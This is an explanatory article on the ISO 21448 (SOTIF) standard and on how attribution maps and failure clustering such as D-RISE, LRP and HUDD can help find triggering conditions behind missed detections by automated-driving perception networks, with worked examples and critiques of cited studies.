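# Explanation methods for finding SOTIF triggering conditions in learned perception

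## What does ISO 21448 ask developers to find?

ISO 21448 is an international standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) of road vehicles. It covers hazards that arise when a vehicle works as built but its design cannot cope with some situation on the road. For example, a camera system with no broken part or software bug can overlook a pedestrian who stands against the sun. The standard requires developers to look for the conditions that cause such behaviour, called *triggering conditions*, and to argue that the risk from those they have not found is acceptably low.

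The search is hard when the camera feeds a neural network, because nobody wrote down the rules by which the network recognises a pedestrian. Several research groups therefore propose starting from the network's mistakes and explaining them. An explanation that shows what the network responded to when it went wrong may point to a triggering condition that nobody had listed. Engineers can also look for these conditions by generating and testing scenarios systematically, usually in simulation (scenario search), or by collecting recordings and incident reports from vehicles on public roads (field data).

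The International Organization for Standardization published the first edition of ISO 21448 in June 2022 (ISO, 2022). It replaced a provisional specification (ISO, 2019) whose clause 7 still had "triggering events" in its title. The 2022 edition extends the scope to every level of driving automation and adds a clause on the period after release. The catalogue entry for the identical British edition, *BS ISO 21448:2022* (BSI, 2022), lists it as current and under review.

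### What functional safety leaves out

An older series of standards, ISO 26262, covers functional safety, which is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions, such as a memory chip failing or a programmer's error making the software depart from its specification. ISO 26262 assumes that the specified function is safe. SOTIF covers cases where that assumption is false. ISO defines SOTIF as the "absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards resulting from functional insufficiencies", in either the intended functionality or its implementation, and explicitly assigns the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms to ISO 21448.

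ISO acknowledges that a functional insufficiency could be read as a kind of systematic fault, but keeps the two separate because the countermeasures differ. Telling them apart seems manageable in practice. A German case study, *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), analyzed how each control loop in a system could lead to an unsafe action and identified 103 causal scenarios. Of these, 55 related to SOTIF, and most of the rest involved faults in control units or communication networks.

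A more consequential confusion is to treat a low ISO 26262 rating as proof that a feature is safe. ISO 26262 grades a hazard by severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability. The least critical combinations are labelled "quality management", meaning that no special safety integrity level applies. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) argue against relying on that label in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. In their example, a car with a hands-off driving feature for motorways is on a similar-looking road right beside the motorway. The perception software places the car on the motorway, and the system offers to take over the steering. ISO 26262 rates this hazard as quality management. With the same severity and controllability, ISO 21448 requires the developer to assess the residual risk, because rare exposure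 does not justify stopping at that stage. The example is hypothetical, but the reasoning applies to any perception network, because a low functional-safety rating does not measure what the network fails to detect.

### From a condition in the world to a late brake

The vocabulary of ISO 21448 forms a causal chain, and the definitions repay a close reading. A triggering condition is a "specific condition of a scenario", one that acts as the initiator of a system reaction that contributes to hazardous behaviour. What it activates is a *functional insufficiency*, of which there are two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a "specification, possibly incomplete", that contributes to hazardous behaviour once something triggers it; ISO's example is an uncommon road sign that the specification omits. A performance insufficiency is a "limitation of the technical capability" with the same effect,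 such as the limited range of a sensor. (Both definitions also cover a failure to catch foreseeable misuse by the driver, which matters little for perception.)

An insufficiency in one element of the system directly causes an *output insufficiency* (a term ISO explains only in a note). For example, the detector, which is the network that outputs boxes and classes for the objects in a camera image or LiDAR scan, may produce a wrong output. That output, alone or together with wrong outputs of other elements, then contributes to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle.

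Suppose a car drives towards a low sun at 50 km/h on a wet road, and a pedestrian steps off the kerb between the camera and the sun. In the image, the pedestrian is a dark shape with indistinct edges, and the wet road reflects a second patch of glare into the lens. The detector, which was trained on few backlit pedestrians, outputs no bounding box, and the car brakes late.

The triggering condition here is the combination of the low sun, the reflecting surface and the pedestrian's position. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, include the missed object itself in the triggering condition of a missed detection, along with other contributing factors such as weather or an unusual appearance. The functional insufficiency is the network's low detection rate for backlit people, which existed before the trip and persists when the car is parked. The missing bounding box is the output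 insufficiency, and the late braking is the hazardous behaviour.

How late the car brakes depends on how long the detector misses the obstacle. At 50 km/h the car covers about 14 metres a second. If the camera delivers ten images a second, one missed frame costs 1.4 metres, which harder braking can make up for, but fifteen missed frames in a row cost 21 metres. In *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) use sudden glare as their example of a one-frame miss that the object tracker will very likely repair. Czarnecki and Kuwajima define the dangerous error as a pattern over time, such as the total duration for which an obstacle goes undetected during an approach. A radar that detects the pedestrian can also keep a camera's miss from becoming hazardous. An experiment that counts a detector's misses on single images therefore measures output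 insufficiencies, but not how many of them would have become hazardous.

The wet road's glare reaches the camera and may help to cause the miss, while its low friction doesn't affect the image and only lengthens the braking distance afterwards. Czarnecki and Kuwajima sort scenario conditions by whether they change the system's input and by whether they help turn hazardous behaviour into harm. A triggering condition must change the input, but not every condition that changes the input is a triggering condition. The colour of an obstacle, for example, changes every image of it but may have had no part in a particular miss. A property that appears in the failing images is therefore only a candidate condition until somebody has tested it as a cause. ISO 21448 uses the term "potential triggering condition" when the ability to initiate the reaction "is not yet established".

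Finding a triggering condition, such as low sun, is different from finding the insufficiency it exposes, such as weak performance on backlit pedestrians. The condition is in the world, and an engineer could find it from recordings and a sun-position table without examining the network. The insufficiency is in the network or in the specification (perhaps nobody required backlit pedestrians in the training data), and it can have other triggers, such as a tunnel exit or the headlights of an oncoming car at night. A second network with different training data might handle the same low sun without trouble.

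The remedy also depends on whether developers know the triggering condition or the underlying insufficiency. Clause 8 of the standard, on modifications, covers both changes to the system and restrictions of the function. Developers who know only the condition can switch the feature off when the sun is low, but that doesn't cover tunnel exits, where pedestrians can also be backlit. If they know that the insufficiency concerns backlit pedestrians in general, they can collect varied examples and retrain. Going by the output alone is worse than either because, as Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, very different triggering conditions can lead to the same output insufficiency and need different countermeasures.

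### Four areas and nine clauses

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Area 1 holds the known scenarios that are not hazardous, area 2 the known hazardous ones, area 3 the unknown hazardous ones and area 4 the unknown ones that are not hazardous. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes how identifying a hazard moves it from area 3 to area 2, and mitigating it then moves it to area 1.

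The usual diagram, a square divided into four fields of which the third should shrink, can be misread as a picture of risk. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) stress in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that the size of a field represents the number of scenarios and does not indicate risk, which also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how severe its consequences can be. A method could find a thousand new hazardous scenarios and barely change the risk if all of them are extremely rare.

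ISO 21448 sets out the work in clauses 5 to 13. Clause 5 covers specification and design, including the operational design domain (ODD), which is the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is meant to operate. Clause 6 covers vehicle-level hazards and the criteria for acceptable risk. Clause 7, "Identification and evaluation of potential functional insufficiencies and potential triggering conditions", is where developers look for both and then judge whether the system's response is acceptable. If it is not, they change the design under clause 8. Clause 9 sets the strategy for verification and validation, clause 10 covers the evaluation of known scenarios, and clause 11 covers that of unknown ones. Clause 12 is the overall judgement before release. Clause 13 covers the operation phase, when problems missed during development may appear in customers' vehicles.

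In the draft that ISO (2021) circulated for a vote, the titles of clauses 10 and 11 read "known hazardous scenarios (Area 2)" and "unknown hazardous scenarios (Area 3)". The published titles omit "hazardous" and the area numbers. The change seems right, since developers cannot tell whether a scenario is hazardous before they have identified it.

Clause 7 of ISO 21448 requires developers to look for unknown triggering conditions. They may draw on field experience, which Reichenbächer and colleagues read as a recommendation, not a requirement. Under clause 11, developers must show with sufficient confidence that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criteria. Reichenbächer and colleagues take this to require statistical testing that represents the possible scenarios fairly. Explaining a network's errors directly helps developers find triggering conditions,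 but it contributes little to showing that the residual risk is acceptable, because explaining observed errors gives no estimate of those not yet observed.

The standard offers sixteen methods for this bounding but no measure of completeness. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a systematic literature review, notes that the standard gives no way to determine how many hazardous scenarios exist or how probable they are. Probability is also difficult to estimate because triggering conditions and traffic situations are in general not independent, a point Reichenbächer and colleagues draw from clause 6. For example, the sun is low on winter afternoons when children walk home from school. Multiplying the share of driving time with low sun by the share with pedestrians on the road would then understate how often the two coincide.

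### Three senses of "unknown"

Area 3 covers several kinds of ignorance, and a method that addresses one may be useless for another. A development team works from a list of scenario factors, which Zhang and colleagues describe as parameters, such as sun angle or road friction, that may affect the performance of at least one driving function.

An *unlisted factor* is one the team never wrote down, so working through the existing list more carefully would not reveal it. Abrecht and colleagues give the electric scooter as an example. Nobody foresaw it, many detection datasets do not contain it, and a detector would generally classify its rider as a pedestrian, although the rider moves faster than any pedestrian can.

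A factor has an *unmeasured effect* when it is on the list but nobody has determined how it influences this particular network. Low sun, for example, is on everyone's list, but developers can only learn by measurement how often this detector misses a backlit pedestrian compared with one in flat light. Retraining the network can make the old measurement useless.

An *unexamined combination* is a set of listed factors that the team has tested separately but never together. For example, a team may have tested low sun on dry roads and wet roads under cloud, but not wet roads in low sun. Twenty factors with four values each allow 4^20 combinations, about 1.1 trillion, which is too many to test. Covering all 3,040 pairs of values is feasible, and there are 72,960 triples, but tests that cover every pair or triple can still miss a hazard that needs five conditions at once.

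Only an unlisted factor is unknown in the strong sense people usually mean by "unknown unknowns". *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) reports that existing approaches did not help to identify novel SOTIF-relevant factors, which would make this the area where the literature has had least to offer. That assessment calls for some caution because the paper presents its own approach. Still, identifying novel factors is the right test for a method that claims to find unknown triggering conditions. Measuring error rates for rain, night and occlusion reveals previously unmeasured effects of known factors, which is useful and considerably easier.

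### Why learned perception makes the analysis hard

For a conventional component, the analysis under clause 7 can start from the design. An engineer reads that the radar has a certain range, or that an algorithm discards objects below a certain size, and works out which situations would make it fail. The engineer has no comparable description of a learned pedestrian detector. The specification may require the system to detect pedestrians at a certain distance and with a certain reliability, but it doesn't define what a pedestrian looks like, which the detector learns from examples in its training images.

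Abrecht and colleagues at the supplier Bosch consider this a strength of neural networks as well as a problem, because it makes them suitable for tasks that nobody can specify in detail. But gaps in the specification become gaps in the data, where they are harder to notice. More effort could not close them completely, because a description of an intersection can cover its lanes, signs, weather and light, but not the practically infinite possibilities at the level of pixels. Two networks with the same architecture and the same test score may also have quite different weaknesses, so an analysis of one does not automatically hold for the other.

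The same paper contains the most systematic list of what can go wrong, with fourteen "safety concerns" that revise the nine in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020). A safety concern is the source of a functional insufficiency in a network, so it comes one step before the start of the SOTIF chain. In one of the paper's examples, the concern is that the training data contained no signs of a certain kind. The triggering condition is a sign of that kind that orders drivers to stop. The network misclassifies it, which is the output insufficiency, and the car may drive on. If the network mistakes the sign for another that also means stop, the error causes no hazard. The table lists all fourteen concerns and illustrates each group with an example from the low-sun case.

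| Origin | Safety concerns | How one of them could bear on the backlit pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Open-world context | limited specifiability of the ODD; insufficient coverage of the ODD; change in the distribution over time | The recordings include few drives into a low sun |
| Data and data sets | leakage between training and test data; poor labels; data biases; mismatch between development data and target domain | Annotators left faint silhouettes unlabelled |
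| Network characteristics | side effects of choices in model building; unreliable uncertainty estimates; brittleness; incomprehensibility | The detection flickers as the glare shifts from frame to frame |
| Analysis and evaluation | misalignment of intention, specification and implementation; metrics blind to safety relevance; unknown predictions for rare cases | A good average score hides the misses |

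The list came from discussions among safety experts and does not include measurements of how often each concern leads to a missed object, so it serves as a guide to where to look. Some entries also describe problems that can mislead the search. For example, poor labels can make a correct output count as an error, and any method that explains errors will then explain an annotator's mistake.

Incomprehensibility is the central entry for the search for triggering conditions. Networks learn their own features, mostly counterintuitive ones, and combine them through many non-linear steps, so an engineer who sees a wrong output usually cannot tell what produced it. According to Abrecht and colleagues, evaluation is then limited to mostly statistical tests of a black box. Explanation methods are meant to recover some insight into how the network produces its outputs. The bibliography of ISO 21448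 already includes a guide to explaining black-box models and a survey of visual interpretability for deep learning, although no clause title mentions such methods.

An attribution map scores each part of the input, or each neuron, by how much it contributed to an output. A concept is a property a person can name, such as "wet road" or "leg", that a method matches to a pattern in the network's internal activations. A slice is a subset of the data defined by shared properties, such as pedestrians at night in dark clothing. Developers can measure the error rate on each slice separately.

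## What can an attribution map say about an object the detector missed?

The argument for attribution maps starts with traceability. If a detector misses a backlit pedestrian, the map might show which parts of the image the network responded to, and an engineer could then use it to identify the triggering condition.

Calderón-Peña, Chockler and Kelly (2024), in *Real-Time Incremental Explanations for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, cite ISO 21448's emphasis on "traceability of performance insufficiencies and their trigger conditions" as a reason for explaining detectors. Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, a systematic review of 84 papers, note that ISO 21448 does not spell out acceptance criteria for AI-based functions, and they offer explainable AI as a promising way to address such gaps. One use they list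 is analysing heat maps of critical scenarios to extract the critical factors. They also warn against confusing importance with causality.

The tool that Calderón-Peña and colleagues built can only explain objects that the tracker has found, so it produces no attribution map for a pedestrian the detector never reports, which is the case that matters most here. It computes a full map for the first frame of a video, then shifts and scales that map as the object moves, which makes it about a hundred times faster than computing a new map for each frame.

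### Scoring a box that the detector never drew

The standard way round this problem is a method called D-RISE, which Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, developed for detectors whose inner workings are inaccessible. It covers parts of the image at random and records what happens to the output:

1. Draw a coarse grid, usually 16 by 16 cells, and keep each cell with a probability of one half. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, blur the edges between cells, and crop it at a random offset. Repeat this to get 5,000 masks.
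2. Lay each mask over the image and run the detector on the result. For every masked image the detector produces many candidate boxes, each with a probability for every class. Some detectors add an objectness score, the probability that the box contains any object at all.
3. Compare each candidate with a target, which is the box and class to be explained, and keep the score of the most similar candidate.
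4. Add up all the masks, each weighted by its score. Pixels that were visible whenever the score was high end up with high values.

The similarity in the third step is the product of three numbers. The first is the intersection over union (IoU) of the two boxes, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. The second is the cosine similarity between their class probabilities, and the third is the candidate's objectness. A candidate with an IoU of 0.7, a class similarity of 0.8 and an objectness of 0.5 scores 0.28. Because the numbers are multiplied, a candidate in the right place but of the wrong class scores low.

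The target in these steps need not be an object the detector reported. For a missed object, the engineer takes the true box from the labelled data and sets both its objectness and the probability of its true class to 1. The map then shows which parts of the image bring the detector's output closest to the correct detection.

Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a backpack that the detector missed. The map highlighted the straps, so the detector had picked up a useful feature, and they suggest that the failure probably happened in later processing. If the map highlights nothing relevant, the network may never have learned the necessary features. A safety engineer should treat these as different insufficiencies, because adding training images of backpacks is a more obvious remedy for missing features than for a failure in later processing.

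D-RISE can explain a missed object but cannot find one, so somebody must already know that an object was missed and where it was. *LFA* (2026), which trains a monitor to recognise frames with errors while the vehicle is driving, shows how developers establish this. They match each detection to a labelled object of the same class with an IoU of at least 0.5, and count every labelled object without a match as missed.

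The engineer also needs the low-confidence boxes that the detector normally discards. If a supplier's detector returns only confident boxes, most masked images of a missed pedestrian will score zero, and the map will be nearly empty regardless of what is in the scene.

Even with those candidates, the formula barely measures whether Faster R-CNN, one of the two detectors in the experiments, was confident enough to report anyone. Cosine similarity compares the proportions among the class probabilities, not their overall size, and Faster R-CNN produces no objectness score for its final candidates, so the third factor drops out. The remaining factors measure whether a candidate is in the right place and has a higher probability for "person" than for "bicycle".

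Computing time is a smaller obstacle. With 5,000 masks, D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image for the detector YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN on a graphics processor of the time. Explaining a gap of fifteen missed frames with Faster R-CNN would have taken about 42 minutes, which is too slow to run in a moving car but acceptable for an investigation afterwards.

### When the glare counts against the pedestrian

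A positive score is the wrong thing to look for when something causes a miss by suppressing the detection. In an invented example, much smaller than a real map, an image of a backlit pedestrian has three regions: the legs (A), the torso (B) and a patch of glare (C). The detector misses the pedestrian in the full image. The engineer covers one region at a time and measures how similar the detector's output is to the true box. The similarity is 0.6 with A and B visible, 0.2 with A and C, and 0.1 with B and C.

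| Region | Mean score when kept | Score when removed | Difference | Sum of scores when kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, legs | 0.40 | 0.10 | +0.30 | 0.8 |
| B, torso | 0.35 | 0.20 | +0.15 | 0.7 |
| C, glare patch | 0.15 | 0.60 | −0.45 | 0.3 |

The glare has the largest effect of the three, and it is negative. A map that shows only positive evidence would highlight the legs and torso and leave the glare blank, like empty road. D-RISE's weighted sum, in the last column, has no negative values either. It gives the glare the lowest value, but in a real image the glare would be surrounded by hundreds of neutral cells with only slightly higher values. An engineer looking for hot spots would correctly conclude that the detector relied on the legs, but this wouldn't explain why it missed the object.

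Subtracting the score with a region removed from the score with it kept solves the display problem but leaves a physical one. Stray light in the lens also lowers the contrast of the pedestrian's outline in regions A and B, and covering the glare patch does not restore it. The −0.45 therefore measures only how much the bright patch itself disturbs the network. If the lost contrast were the whole cause of the miss, covering the patch would change nothing, and the glare would get a value near zero despite being responsible. To measure the glare's full effect, the engineer needs an image of the same scene without it.

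Masking works much better when the cause is a small object that pushes the detector towards a wrong answer. Petsiuk and colleagues tested this by putting a coloured dot at one corner of every box around a fire hydrant in the training images and then training YOLOv3 on them. Afterwards, a dot on the background could make the detector report a hydrant that wasn't there, and the D-RISE map correctly highlighted the dot. This is good evidence that the method can find an unexpected trigger, but this trigger was compact, it raised the score of a box the detector had reported, and the researchers knew what it was before they looked.

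### Starting from the output and working back

Other attribution methods use the network's internal calculations instead of thousands of masked images. Gradient methods compute how much a small change in each pixel would change one output score. Grad-CAM, a common variant, combines the gradients at an intermediate layer with that layer's activations, which gives a coarser map.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Each neuron's share of the score, called its relevance, is divided among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed. If a neuron has a relevance of 0.8 and its two inputs contributed 3 units and 1 unit to its activation, they receive 0.6 and 0.2. In the simplest version, the total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel values add up to the output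 score. Some LRP rules keep negative contributions and others discard them, so the choice of rule determines whether the map can show evidence that lowered the score, such as glare. Each type of layer also needs its own rule, so engineers have to adapt LRP to every new architecture.

Both approaches need a score to start from. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore argue that gradient-based methods cannot explain a missed object, because there is no output to propagate from. This is true of the detector's final list of boxes, but a candidate for the missed object often exists inside the detector. A study two years later measured how often this happens.

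### Which part of the detector failed

*What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) examines which component of a detector caused it to miss an object. The detectors in the study first propose regions that may contain an object, then adjust each region's bounding box (regression) and assign it a class, which can be "background". Finally, they remove duplicates by keeping only the most confident of several overlapping boxes (non-maximum suppression).

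The procedure compares the intermediate results with the true box of the missed object. If an adjusted box overlaps the object with an IoU of at least 0.5, the detector had located it, and the class scores identify the later error. If the correct class scored at least 0.3, duplicate removal discarded a correct detection in favor of a worse one. If only a wrong class reached 0.3, the detector misclassified the object, and if no class did, it classified the object as background. If no adjusted box fits, the procedure checks the original proposals. If one of them fits, the regression made the fit worse. Otherwise, the detector never proposed a box that fit the object.

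Miller and colleagues ran this on two detectors, using COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. Faster R-CNN missed roughly three in ten objects and RetinaNet about a third. The table gives the share of those misses that each mechanism caused.

| Mechanism | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| No proposal fits the object | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| Regression spoils a fitting proposal | 2.5% | 0.1% |
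| Classifier takes the object for background | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| Classifier confuses it with another class | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| A worse box displaces the correct one | 7.1% | 6.6% |

The last three rows together show that a well-placed box existed for 77.5% of the objects that Faster R-CNN missed and for 94% of those that RetinaNet missed. An engineer with access to the network could start a gradient or LRP calculation from that box's score for the correct class. The resulting map may be poor, however, since Petsiuk and colleagues found that gradient maps of single class scores were poor even for detected objects.

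The figures also help to interpret the backpack example. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that when a map highlights sensible features, the detector may have failed when removing duplicates. On COCO, that step accounted for about 7% of misses. Far more often, the classifier received a well-placed box and labelled it background. A D-RISE map does not distinguish between these two failures.

Knowing the component helps with repair but doesn't identify a triggering condition. A pedestrian against the sun and one in dark clothing at night could both be classified as "background". Miller and colleagues also tested the detectors on photographs taken in low light and found much the same pattern as on COCO. Faster R-CNN classified the object as background in 54.0% of misses, and its overall miss rate hardly changed. They suspect that the two collections are similar because both consist of pictures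 from the internet.

Unusual viewpoints changed how the detectors missed objects. In images of a person rotating objects in front of a robot, confusion between classes rose by 44.2 percentage points for Faster R-CNN and 54.6 for RetinaNet. In images from robots in an underground competition, the background class instead accounted for 82.8% and 94.6% of misses, respectively. A change in the mix of mechanisms can therefore alert developers that a new environment causes different failures. In both cases, though, the researchers already knew what was special about the images from how they were collected.

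### Maps for LiDAR detectors

LiDAR sensors measure distance with laser pulses and produce a cloud of points instead of an image. Masking works poorly on such data because the points are numerous and unevenly spread, so *FFAM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the detector's internal features. It breaks them down into 64 recurring patterns, which tend to correspond to parts such as wheels or car doors, and adds up how strongly each location activates them to produce a map of the whole scene. To narrow the map to one object, *FFAM* multiplies it by the gradients of that object's detection. It then transfers the values to the original points.

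The comparison on the KITTI driving dataset used two standard tests. A deletion test removes the most highly rated points first and measures how quickly the predicted box deteriorates, so lower scores are better. An insertion test adds those points first to an empty scene, so higher scores are better. FFAM scored 0.071 on deletion and 0.907 on insertion, while OccAM, a masking method that extends D-RISE to point clouds, scored 0.286 and 0.863. The highest-rated point lay inside the object's true box in 99.1% of cases for FFAM and 94.6% for OccAM. On the more crowded scenes of the Waymo Open dataset, the figures were 97.5% and 69.1%.

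All of these figures come from objects that the detector had found and located well. FFAM starts from a detection, so it has the same difficulty with misses as the gradient methods for images. Liu and colleagues do examine the opposite error, false positives, in which the detector reports an object that isn't there or places its box badly. On average, the maps for false positives looked similar to those for correct detections. The clearest difference was that false positives contained only about a third as many points per unit of volume. Sparse points are a plausible triggering condition, since distance and occlusion both produce them, but counting the points in each box would have revealed this difference without an attribution map.

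### What newer detectors have added

Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and YOLOv3 are now old designs. Miller and colleagues left transformer-based detectors to future work, and their five mechanisms would need changes to work on those detectors. Masking methods transfer more easily because they need only the detector's inputs and outputs.

In *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested this on Grounding DINO and Florence-2, which find objects from a text description. Their method divides the image into about 100 regions that follow visible edges. It ranks the regions by repeatedly adding the one that most improves a two-part score, instead of by random masking. One part is high if the regions chosen so far are enough to detect the object, and the other is high if the detector fails without them. Both parts use overlap multiplied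 by the confidence for the correct class, which avoids the blind spot of cosine similarity.

For missed objects, Chen and colleagues again used the true box and class as the target. They drew three missed objects from each of the 80 COCO classes and 534 from rare classes of LVIS, a dataset with over a thousand categories. In an insertion test with Grounding DINO, their maps improved on earlier methods by 36.7% on COCO and 64.3% on LVIS. They also checked whether the detector finds the object with confidence above its usual threshold when given only the regions the map ranks highest.

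That check comes closer to the glare example than anything in D-RISE. If the detector misses a pedestrian in the full image but finds them when the bright patch is left out, the patch was interfering. The method's guarantee is weaker here, because a step-by-step search is certain to reach at least 63% of the best possible score only if adding a region never lowers the score, and a region that suppresses the detection breaks this condition. The improved scores are still real measurements, but they come from general photographs with no labels for why an object was hard to detect. They show that the maps find regions that matter to the detector, but not whether an engineer would recognise a triggering condition in them.

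Later work on current detectors has not closed that gap. *FireRescue* (2025) applies Grad-CAM to YOLOv12n, a small, recent detector, on drone images of fire scenes. The maps show almost no activation at the fire trucks the detector missed, and the paper presents this as the reason for the misses. The low activation is closer to a restatement of the misses than an explanation, because a detector that doesn't respond to a truck will show little activation there whether the cause is smoke, occlusion or a lack of similar trucks in the training data.

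False positives are easier to interpret than misses. *Det-LIME* (2026), which explains detections of marine animals with an approach similar to D-RISE's, traces some false penguin detections to nearby albatrosses and to places where rock meets grass, which a person can see and name. When the detector misses an object, the map usually highlights the object itself or nothing.

A map can also be unfaithful to the network. Some widely used methods produce nearly the same map after researchers randomise the network's weights, although D-RISE passed this randomisation test.

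### From a region to the name of a condition

Suppose a faithful map with negative values marks a bright patch beside the missed pedestrian. The map gives the patch's position and its contribution to the score. The patch could be the low sun, its reflection on the wet road, an oncoming headlight or a white van, and each would lead to a different entry in the list of triggering conditions. The pixel values are compatible with all four, so an engineer has to look at the image and decide. Fog or general darkness is harder still to identify, because it affects every region and there is no particular place for the map to mark.

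Kuznietsov and colleagues describe a case where a heat map did locate sun glare in driving images. The network had been trained to recognise sun glare, so the name of the condition came from the people who labelled the training data. A pedestrian detector has no class for sun glare, so its maps can only show what raised or lowered the score for "pedestrian".

Software can try to name the condition in a separate step. *VISLIX* (2025), a tool for finding weaknesses in vision models, produces written explanations of individual errors. For a dog that a detector missed, it lists a wooden object in front of the face, the partly hidden body, dark lighting and the close-up view. A person would understand all four conditions, and any of them might have caused the miss, but the explanation gives no way to tell which one did. Another explanation, for a teddy bear that the detector mistook for a dog,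 attributes the error to a piece of brown food, and the paper marks this explanation as incorrect.

To tell whether the wooden object or the dark lighting mattered, an engineer needs more than one image. If the detector also misses dogs in dark rooms when nothing is in front of them, lighting is the more likely cause. Several research groups therefore compare the attribution maps of many failures.

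## How are thousands of failures grouped into a few candidate conditions?

A network that reads a driver's gaze from a cabin camera misclassified 5,371 of 132,630 test images. Explaining each error separately would mean going through 5,371 attribution maps, and one map often fits several explanations, as with the missed dog in the dark room. Grouping the failures first helps with both problems. If forty failing images share a cause, the engineer can look for what all forty have in common and discard conditions that occur in only a few.

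The gaze network was a test case for HUDD (heatmap-based unsupervised debugging of deep neural networks). Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues developed HUDD at the University of Luxembourg with IEE, a supplier of in-cabin sensors, and described it in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020). HUDD uses an algorithm to group failing inputs that may share a cause into failure clusters. Fahmy and colleagues call these "root cause clusters", but the name overstates what clustering can show, since similarity doesn't establish a cause.

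### Clustering by what the network responded to

HUDD compares the relevance values that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) assigns to the neurons inside the network:

1. For every failing image, run LRP and keep the relevance of each neuron in each layer. In AlexNet, the older image classifier behind most of the test cases, the map for the eighth layer has 169 × 256 = 43,264 values.
2. Rescale the values of each layer so that the lowest relevance found in any failing image becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
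3. Compute the Euclidean distance between the maps of every pair of images: subtract matching values, square the differences, add them up and take the square root.
4. Start with each image as its own cluster. Repeatedly merge the two clusters whose union adds least to the variance within clusters (Ward's method).
5. Stop at the number of clusters beyond which further splitting barely makes them tighter.
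6. Do this for every layer and keep the result from the layer with the tightest clusters.
7. Give the clusters to an engineer, who looks at a few images from each and names what they have in common.

In an invented example, a layer has only four neurons. Two images of backlit pedestrians produce the maps (0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.2, 0.9, 0.1), and an image of a pedestrian in dark clothing at night produces (0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.7). The first two maps are 0.2 apart, and the third is about 1.4 from each of them. The algorithm therefore merges the two backlit images first, without any information about light or clothing.

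The maps don't need to make sense to a person. For linear layers, HUDD uses an LRP rule that counts only positive weights, so its maps cannot show glare as negative evidence. Two images with the same glare could still have similar maps and end up in the same cluster. The engineer would then look at the original images, where the glare is visible.

Fahmy and colleagues use internal layers because these filter out irrelevant details such as the background, but the values in a convolutional layer still correspond to positions in the image. This hardly matters for cropped pictures of eyes, which always show the eye in about the same place. In road images, one backlit pedestrian may be at the left edge and another at the right, and their heatmaps could be very different even though the cause of the failure is the same. HUDD also starts LRP from the class the network chose or, if the network outputs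 coordinates, from the coordinate with the largest error. When the network misses a pedestrian, there is no such class or coordinate to start from.

The choice of layer also has a technical weakness. HUDD measures tightness by the average distance between images in a cluster, weighted by cluster size and divided by the number of clusters. Rescaling puts all values between 0 and 1 but doesn't correct for the number of values in each map. Two maps with 43,264 values each can be up to 208 apart, compared with 64 for maps with 4,096 values. Other things being equal, the comparison therefore favours small layers and results with many clusters, though neither makes a cluster easier to interpret.

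The 5,371 gaze failures form about 14.4 million pairs. Across the six networks in the study, this stage took between 40 minutes and 14 hours, which is acceptable for an analysis that can run overnight.

### What the clusters contained

Five of the six networks process images of people's faces or eyes. The sixth classifies pictures of traffic signs but doesn't have to find the signs in a street scene. The table shows how many clusters HUDD produced and how many images an engineer would inspect at five per cluster, the number Fahmy and colleagues assumed. The last column gives the results of a test for plausible causes.

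| Network | Failing images | Clusters | Images to inspect | Clusters with a plausible cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 16 | 80 | 13 of 15 |
| Open or closed eyes | 506 | 14 | 70 | 8 of 14 |
| Head pose | 1,580 | 17 | 85 | 15 of 17 |
| Facial landmarks | 1,554 | 71 | 355 | not tested |
| Glasses | 838 | 14 | 70 | not tested |
| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 20 | 100 | not tested |

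(The paper gives 16 clusters for the gaze network in one place and 15 in another.)

Reducing 5,371 images to 80 by clustering has an advantage over picking 80 at random when a cause of failure is rare. If a condition accounts for 1% of the failures, a random sample of 80 has a 45% chance of containing no example of it, and one or two examples would be easy to miss. A cluster puts five examples side by side. This matters for SOTIF because rare conditions barely affect a network's average accuracy. In the gaze data, for instance, the simulator seldom produced heads turned fully to one side, where one eye is barely visible.

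The test for plausible causes used simulated images, for which the researchers knew every setting, such as the gaze angle or how far the eye was open. They listed settings and the values at which they expected errors, for example a gaze angle on the boundary between two classes. A cluster passed if one of the listed settings varied at most half as much within the cluster as among all failing images, and if that setting's average within the cluster was close to a listed value. Of the 46 clusters, 36 passed. This is a good result, but it falls short of the abstract's claim that HUDD identified "all the distinct root causes".

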